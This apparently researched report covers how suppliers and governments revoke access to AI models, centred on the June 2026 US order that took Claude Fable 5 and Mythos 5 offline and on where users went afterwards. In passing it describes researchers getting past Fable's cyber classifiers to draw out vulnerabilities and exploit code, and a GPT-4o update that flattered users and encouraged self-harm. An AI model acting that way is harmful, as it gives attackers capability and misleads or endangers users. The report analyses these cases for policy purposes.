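# How the power to revoke access to AI models can push users toward models that nobody can revoke

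## What revoking access to an AI model means, and why it might drive users away

Most people who use an advanced AI model never hold a copy of it. They type into an app, or their software sends requests over the internet, and computers belonging to the model's developer or a cloud company send back the answers. Whoever runs those computers can stop the service. Revocation means that a supplier or government ends some or all users' access to a system they were using. This is useful for safety, because someone can cut off access if a model proves dangerous or a customer proves to be a criminal. But it also creates a risk for customers who have built something important on the model, and many of them have alternatives. They can download a model that nobody can take back, or buy from a supplier in another country. The worry is that governments and companies that revoke access too readily will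 push users onto systems they cannot switch off.

### Hosted models and downloadable ones

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. With a closed, or hosted, model, the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners. With an open-weight model, the developer posts them online for anyone to download, run and modify. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer scale of access. Some developers let no outsider use a model, some offer it only through one app, some let other companies' software send it requests, and some let customers adapt it with further training. The developer keeps the weights in all these cases, but it cannot get them back once it has posted them.

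A company that hosts a model can watch for abuse and investigate it, slow a customer's access or cut it off, improve the safeguards, and withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses them all over a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model released in August 2025, which people download more than three million times a month.

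There are partial remedies. Download sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, as Bengio and colleagues note, but not someone who has kept a copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Many open-weight models run on rented cloud servers, where the cloud company can monitor and ban customers, but a banned customer can move the same model to another host.

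### Four ways to lose access

The most common way to revoke access is to ban a single user. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub*. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Anthropic itself writes the rules, looks for breaches and hears the appeals.

A supplier can also shut out a whole country. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its existing bar on places such as China to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms based in those places (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic chose to do this, but a government can force a similar result through export control, a law that requires a company to get official permission before it supplies a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

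Retiring an old model is more routine. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model and recommends a replacement. After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.5 customers that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. The supplier alone decides to retire a model, mainly to free capacity for newer ones. Anthropic concedes that users who value a particular model have to switch and that researchers can no longer use it in later comparisons.

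An emergency shutdown revokes everyone's access at once because someone with the authority to order it thinks the system is dangerous. The supplier can always do this, but governments' powers differ. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to suspend an account, cut off users' access or shut a model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order companies to use those means. The bill covers only companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar interface, so it would not apply to a developer that only posts weights for download.

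These categories can overlap. The US order of June 2026 was an export control aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to disable two models for all its customers to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

A law-abiding firm can do a lot to avoid a ban, and it can plan around a model's announced retirement date. But it can do almost nothing to avoid an emergency shutdown, which comes without notice and affects careful customers as much as careless ones.

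### The argument and its weak points

The case against using the power freely has four steps:

1. A supplier or government can protect people only from use that is still on a system it controls.
2. Users count the risk of a cut-off as a cost of staying on that system.
3. They have substitutes that the same supplier or government cannot withdraw.
4. A power used too readily may therefore cover less use, and give less protection, than one used sparingly.

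*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a version of this argument about AI restrictions in general. If authorities tighten access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects demand to move to informal tools and to suppliers outside Western regulation, where oversight is minimal. Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more of the activity visible. The paper's evidence is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of export-controlled Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, which found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people work around restrictions. But an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot has usually escaped only the employer's control, and the chatbot's supplier can still monitor and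 ban the account.

That distinction exposes a gap in the claim about coverage, which otherwise looks true almost by definition. A firm that leaves one American developer for another is still within reach of an American regulator. If it moves to a model hosted in China, the American regulator can't monitor or withdraw the system, but somebody else still can. If it runs a copy on its own machines, nobody outside the firm can do either.

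It is unclear whether users consider the risk of losing access when they choose a model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, think governments should. They describe access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies. Some suppliers already use this risk as a selling point. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Such advertising is better evidence of what sellers believe about buyers than of what buyers will do. Many customers may think a cut-off too unlikely to plan for. Others would leave anyway because of price, and a government's promise never to revoke access would not win them back. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one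 developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek, a Chinese one.

There is better evidence on substitutes, which shows that open-weight models perform well but lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The lag varies by task. On cyber tasks, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months in the summer, down from an earlier range of six to ten. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In biological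 risk, an area that worries regulators, there was hardly any gap even in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on a test of relevant practical knowledge.

A few months' lag matters more to some users than to others. A firm that summarises contracts may barely notice it, but physicists do. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) calls open models qualitatively less useful for general work in theoretical physics and warns that researchers confined to them would be at a disadvantage. Hardware is another obstacle. Gomes observes that the vast majority of countries and organisations cannot host frontier models, and the largest open ones are enormous; Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Users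 without the machines to run such models can rent them or use smaller models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within about a year. So most users have some substitute, but for many it is an older or smaller model, or one on somebody else's servers.

The conclusion is the least certain step because it depends on how many users leave, and users who fear losing access have an alternative to leaving.

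### A worked example: stay, hedge or leave

In this invented example, a hosted model is worth 100 a year to a firm, and an open-weight model is worth 85. A cut-off from the hosted model costs the firm 200, because work stops and staff have to rebuild in a hurry. The chance of a cut-off in any year is p.

If the firm stays on the hosted model and prepares nothing, it can expect 100 − 200p. If it moves to the open model it gets 85, whatever the government or the supplier does. Leaving is the better choice when

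100 − 200p < 85, which means p > 15/200, or 7.5%.

One cut-off every thirteen years would be enough to drive this firm away.

Now suppose the firm can keep a fallback for 5 a year: an open-weight model, installed and tested, to which its software can switch. A cut-off then costs 40 instead of 200, and the firm can expect 100 − 5 − 40p, or 95 − 40p. The fallback is worth buying when

95 − 40p > 100 − 200p, which means p > 5/160, or about 3%.

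The firm still prefers the hosted model with a fallback to the open model alone as long as

95 − 40p > 85, which means p < 10/40, or 25%.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Hosted, no fallback | Hosted, with fallback | Open model only | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 94.6 | 85 | Stay unprepared |
| 5% | 90 | 93 | 85 | Hedge |
| 10% | 80 | 91 | 85 | Hedge |
| 20% | 60 | 87 | 85 | Hedge |
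| 30% | 40 | 83 | 85 | Leave |

A firm hedges when it prepares a fallback but keeps using the hosted model, and exits when it moves its work off the hosted model altogether. In this example, the firm exits once the chance of a cut-off reaches 7.5% if it cannot hedge, or 25% if it can, so a cheap fallback keeps a customer who is worried about a cut-off on the hosted system. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend hedging with open-weight models and negotiating guarantees of access, but they warn that the open-weight hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume.

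As open models catch up, the same risk of a cut-off drives out more customers. If the open model is worth 90 instead of 85, the hedging firm leaves once the risk reaches 12.5%. If it is worth 95, hedging is never worthwhile, because the firm would spend 5 a year to keep a model that is only 5 better. The firm instead stays unprepared until the risk reaches 2.5%, then switches to the open model.

The sums leave out the cost of moving, which would keep firms in place for longer, and the trouble of running a model without a supplier to fix it. They also assume that the firm weighs a loss of 200 only by its probability. If such a loss could bankrupt the firm, it would hedge or leave sooner. Firms don't know p and have to guess it from how suppliers and governments have behaved, so a single surprising shutdown can raise the guess a good deal.

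Hedging leaves a regulator in a very different position from exit. A firm that hedges still uses the hosted model day to day, so the supplier can monitor that use, fix faults and ban abusers. If the supplier shuts the model down, the firm switches to its fallback. The shutdown has still worked if the model itself was the danger, but if the danger was something a customer was doing with the model, a customer with a fallback can carry on doing it. A firm that has left the hosted model is outside the supplier's control both in everyday use and during a shutdown.

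### What the regulator loses

Suppose the protection a regulator can give is proportional to the share of AI use that its power to revoke access covers. If that share falls from 90% to 60%, the regulator can give a third less protection.

This holds if the users who leave are as risky as those who stay. The loss is a fifth if they are half as risky, and three fifths if they are three times as risky. The two sides in the debate over restricting open-weight models disagree about, among other things, which figure is closer to the truth.

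A regulator that intervenes more often should also stop more harm among the users it still covers, which could offset the loss of coverage. If coverage falls from 90% to 60%, the regulator would have to prevent 50% more harm per unit of covered use to break even (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9). It might manage this if it had intervened far too rarely before, but that would be hard if it was already catching most of the serious cases.

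The assumption that harm is proportional to use works for common harms such as fraud or bad advice. It works less well for rare and severe harms, because a few capable people with a downloaded model may be enough to cause them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A shutdown order can't stop someone from doing that on their own hardware, whether the order covers 90% of the world's AI use or 60%.

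## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations that use it to defend computer systems through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

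### From launch to shutdown

The underlying model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable's safeguards exist to keep that skill from the public. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request looks like part of a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only something harmless. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of cyber skills, though Anthropic said somebody probably would in time.

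Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

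The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern and took effect at once.

The order allowed American customers to keep using the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people use a model without logging in to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. An American firm's account may therefore carry requests from a contractor in India or a German engineer in Texas. To cut off only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know who was using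 its customers' software.

Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Customers whose software could switch models lost some quality but kept their service, and the easiest fallback was another Anthropic model. Greenberg Traurig still advised companies to check customer commitments and data rules before rerouting work.

### Why access might count as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, in confidence and without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

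The order covered people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals.

The theory works best for employees who handle the model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein notes that a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. The theory works much less well for customers, who send a question and get an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is a "release". BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The deemed-export rule also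 exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

Commerce could reply that access may leak some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Commerce could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That argument would more easily support a ban on those answers than a ban on the model, but the letter named the models.

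The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It did not say which military-intelligence use Fable enabled.

Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it novel and uncertain. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such access. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

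### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government's case comes mainly from Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein relays. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the order was a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China could use the jailbreak to access Mythos's abilities, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes this to anonymous sources and treats it as unconfirmed.

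Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, so the finding was somewhat more serious than customers first heard.

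Anthropic was defending its own product when it reported these results, but they are specific enough for others with the Amazon report to check. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, and a more determined attacker might have got further with a similar method.

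Kimi models are open-weight, so if Anthropic is right about the finding, the government cut off everyone's access to a capability that was still available for download. The order makes more sense if the real danger was that attackers would gain access to Mythos's full skills, because downloadable models were still several months behind on cyber tasks.

Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. The limits it placed on OpenAI two weeks later make this explanation less likely, though OpenAI had to delay a launch, while Anthropic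 had to withdraw a product already in use.

Anthropic's statement on the night of the order supported a government power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism. But the company objected to the order's threshold. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. Reddie agrees that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is unattainable for now.

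### Nineteen days to full restoration

Mythos came back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. By approving organisations instead of individuals, Commerce avoided having to check nationality. This was practical for a hundred vetted institutions but could not have worked for Fable's public users.

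The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

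Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Because Fable is hosted, the fix and its side effects reached every user at once. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless coding work more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model refused basic questions in biology.

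It is unclear why the government relented. The safeguards had improved and Anthropic had made its commitments. But The Next Web notes that several outlets also credited industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading American model was offline. If they are right, the risk of losing users to other suppliers was already limiting how long the government would keep a model offline.

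### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was almost ready when the Fable order arrived. The company had been showing it to officials for about a month and expected to release it in stages. It had not expected the government to approve each customer, but it agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had cleared. The limit covered all three versions, including the small, cheap one. OpenAI called it a short-term step and said such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders against cyberattacks.

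The arrangement lasted 13 days. After more testing by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that testing with the government is voluntary.

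That is hard to reconcile with a launch at which the government approved every customer. Still, a company may give in to a request when it has just seen an order take a competitor's best product offline.

Fable's customers lost a tool they were already using, whereas the delay to GPT-5.6 made users wait for an improvement that nobody had built anything on yet. A review before launch can delay a hosted model without making it riskier to depend on, provided that the government does not reconsider its decision afterwards.

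### Reactions abroad

Many politicians outside the United States saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off their countries' AI. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. Tom Tugendhat, a former UK security minister, criticised his country for putting safety regulation ahead of building its own AI. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe and the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau both compared relying on foreign AI to relying on infrastructure that somebody else can unplug. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects these and similar remarks from Finland and Germany. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

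Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) reports that allies were unsettled by the cut-off when they arrived at the G7 summit in France the following week. The leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to advanced American models. Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington for the signing. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and AI models, but he returned without it.

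*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that the alarm was overblown. On this view, the administration reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak and used export controls because it had no other tool. A government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without making its most profitable companies turn customers away.

The events mostly support this reading. Americans lost Fable at the same time as everyone else, the trigger was a security report, and the government asked for nothing from any ally in return for lifting the order. But the only tool available sorts people by nationality, and when access to Mythos began to return, organisations in the United States got it first. Losing a model does the same harm to a hospital in Manchester whether or not Washington intended it. Reiners accepts part of this and urges the United States to guarantee access,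 noting that officials have so far preferred to keep their freedom to act.

Speeches are weak evidence that anyone will leave, because politicians who already wanted a national AI industry had good reason to cite the shutdown. Some of the same complaints had already come up in February at a summit in New Delhi.

### The controls that remain in late 2026

American controls on access to particular models loosened after the G7 meeting, and both of the June restrictions were over by 9 July, although Reiners writes that controls on frontier models have only tightened since the meeting. But "is informed" letters are confidential, so outsiders can't be certain that no other developer has received one.

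A voluntary system of review before release remains. It is based on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Fable letter. The order required agencies to design a classified test of models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

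The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model, but it also leaves intact any power that an agency already has under other laws. Both provisions were in force when Commerce acted against Fable under export law, so the licensing provision gives customers little assurance that Commerce won't send a second letter.

The White House showed companies the resulting framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open-weight models and says it does not restrict them after release. The framework therefore leaves out the models that most need a check before release, since nobody can withdraw them later. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The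 Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

Export law has moved away from controlling models. In November, BIS removed the category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The same rule tightened control over remote use of advanced chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Because the licence applies to the shipment of the chip, BIS did not have to claim that using a computer from abroad is an export, which was the doubtful step in the Fable order.

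The Commerce Department can still send another letter, and Congress has not set a standard for when it should. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, has not become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects them to investigate export decisions, companies' testing of their models and the hosting of Chinese open-weight models. It also expects questions about the independence of CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

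## What users did during and after the June 2026 suspension

If the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 pushed users towards open-weight models, use of those models should have jumped soon after 12 June. The jump should have been largest among people who had been using Fable and among non-Americans, whom the order singled out. It should also have lasted beyond 1 July, when Fable came back, because customers who left for fear of another cut-off would have no reason to return when the first one ended.

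Use of open-weight models grew very quickly in 2026, but the growth began before the order, and the jumps in use match the release dates of new models more closely than they match 12 June. As far as anyone can trace them, Fable's users mostly switched to another Anthropic model.

### Where Fable's users went

The most detailed evidence comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), although its subject was whether models with better test scores help programmers finish more work. The suspension was a good natural experiment for this question because it took Fable away from everyone at once, whether or not they wanted to stop using it.

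Hua followed the developers through GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers propose changes to a project by opening pull requests, which are then merged or rejected. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line to a pull request that credits Claude and names the model. Hua found 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during the three days when it was first available. The control group was 8,908 developers whose pull requests named Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model, at least once between 26 May and 15 July but never named Fable.

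The study divides the Fable group's requests into four periods: before the release, the three days of access, the suspension, and the two weeks after Fable's return. It compares changes in the share of requests merged within seven days with those in the control group on the same dates. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of anything that affected both groups on a given day, such as a slow service.

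During the three days of access, 82.3% of the Fable group's Claude-labelled requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, only 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable came back, its share recovered to 26.9%.

That last figure probably overstates how wary developers were of Fable. Another 33.7% of the labelled requests in those two weeks credited Claude without naming a model, mostly because of one developer's custom label. Excluding those requests, Fable's share is about 41%. Fable also came back on worse terms. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of usage data and online discussion, lists a weekly usage cap, a switch to paying by credits after 7 July, and the new safeguard that passes some coding requests to Opus 4.8. A developer could have stayed with Opus for any of these reasons without considering export controls.

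Losing Fable did little visible harm to the developers' work. The share of their requests that was merged was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access to it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect may be zero. They each opened 4.8 requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Merging is a lenient test, because in a sample of 2,019 requests, the developer who opened the request also merged it 95% of the time, which shows only that the developer was satisfied with the code.

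The suspension caused Fable's users little disruption because they had used it for only three days and could switch to another Anthropic model in the same tools. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a similar judgement from the research firm Forrester, which thought Anthropic's direct losses would be limited because companies had not yet built Fable deeply into their systems. An order that took away every Claude model, or a model that firms had relied on for a year, would have given users much more reason to leave Anthropic.

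### The work that Hua could not see

Hua identified models by their Claude labels, so could not tell when a developer moved to OpenAI or to a Chinese open-weight model. Of the 253 developers who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened one with a Claude label, and only 6.7% of the group's pull requests had one. The study can show a move to Opus 4.8 for three quarters of that 6.7%, or about 5% of all the group's requests. For the 93% without a label, Hua does not know which AI tool the developer used, if any.

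A missing label doesn't mean that a developer had stopped using Claude. Hua separately checked 1,219 merged requests whose underlying code changes named a Claude model, and more than a fifth had no Claude line in their description.

The labels allow a rough test of whether developers stopped using Anthropic's models. Requests with a Claude label made up 6.7% of the group's requests in the weeks before Fable's release, 16.5% while Fable was first available, 6.7% during the suspension and 8.1% after it. Fable's launch seems to have caused a rise in labelled Claude work, which ended when Fable went offline. If many of these developers had left Anthropic altogether, the share should have fallen below its level before the release. The unlabelled work could still hide a small move to other suppliers.

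These developers were also probably more attached to Anthropic than most customers, since they tried a new Anthropic model within three days of its release. Hua compares them by the model they used, not by nationality, so the study can't show whether foreigners reacted more strongly than Americans.

### Open-weight models on Vercel's gateway

A gateway is a service that passes requests from customers' software to models from many developers, so its records can show customers moving between suppliers. Vercel, an American cloud company, runs one on which customers can switch models by changing one line of code. Each month it publishes the models' shares of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and of spending, which it estimates from list prices.

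| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | 61% |
| May | at least 17% | under 4% | 65% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

The August figures come from *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026), which gives April's token share as 13% instead of 11%. Vercel revises its figures for earlier months as its data and methods change. The May figure is a minimum because it counts only DeepSeek, the largest open-weight developer.

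May is the most important month for judging cause, because the order did not yet exist. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May. Two new models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, accounted for nearly all of the May share. V4 Flash cost between a twentieth and a fiftieth as much as comparable Anthropic models, and Vercel thinks customers also found it good enough for real products. DeepSeek's share grew by more than 16 percentage points in May and by less than 6 in June, when it reached 22.6%, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

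A monthly average can't show what happened on 12 June, but daily data could. Vercel's *AI Gateway Leaderboards* explains how anyone can download each model's and each developer's daily share since 1 October 2025. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts the open-weight share at 28.4% on 24 June, in the middle of the suspension, which is slightly below the average for the whole month. If the order had caused a lasting jump, the share in late June should have been above that average. A single day proves little, though, and the daily data do not separate Fable's former users from other customers or Americans from foreigners.

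In its first four days, before the suspension, Fable received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable's daily volume returned almost exactly to its pre-suspension level in July, but nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before.

This could be true even if all the original customers came back. If 100 teams tried Fable in June and all returned in July along with 900 newcomers, nine in ten July teams would be new. The volume figure is more informative. Because the newcomers accounted for some of July's use, the original teams must together have used Fable less than at launch. Some may have left, and others may have finished trying it out.

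Events in August suggest that price mattered more to users than trust. Kitson reports that nine in ten teams using Fable cut back on it, and that more of them moved to Anthropic's new Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 cost about half as much per token, but the same company or government could withdraw it just as easily. Fable's share of gateway spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%, while Anthropic's total share hardly changed.

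Total use of the gateway grew by 59% in July. Open-weight use roughly doubled, and use of everything else, mostly closed models, grew by more than 40%, so the falling share does not mean that customers abandoned closed models. Much of the open-weight growth came from additional work, some of which might not have been worth doing at Anthropic's prices.

### The Chinese lead on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is another gateway, popular with independent developers. Its public rankings show which country's models process more text. This is not quite the same as comparing open and closed models, but most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. In late November, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reported that Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones for 30 weeks in a row. Counting back from the week that ended on 22 November puts the start of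 the lead in the week that ended on 3 May, almost six weeks before the order.

China's *National Business Daily* published weekly totals throughout June, counting only the models on OpenRouter's list of the most used.

| Week | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | American models (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 June | 14.2 | 3.2 |
| 8–14 June | 18.4 | 5.7 |
| 15–21 June | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| 22–28 June | 20.4 | 4.3 |

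The sharpest swing towards Chinese models came before Fable existed. In the first week of June, use of Chinese models rose by 27% while use of American models fell by 25%, according to 宋 (2026) in *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑！全球前5中占4席，DeepSeek稳居第1；Claude跌出前5*. In the third week, the first full week of the suspension, use of Chinese models rose by 2% and use of American models by under 1%, according to 宋 (2026) in *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑*. Use of Opus 4.8 rose by 36%, which fits Hua's finding about where Fable's users went.

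In the last week of June, American use fell by 26% and Chinese use rose by 8%. Much of this change comes from the way the list works, though it could also reflect a delayed reaction to the suspension. When an American model drops off the list, the American total no longer includes any of its remaining use. 宋 (2026) reported in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped off that week, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 joined with 2.1 trillion tokens.

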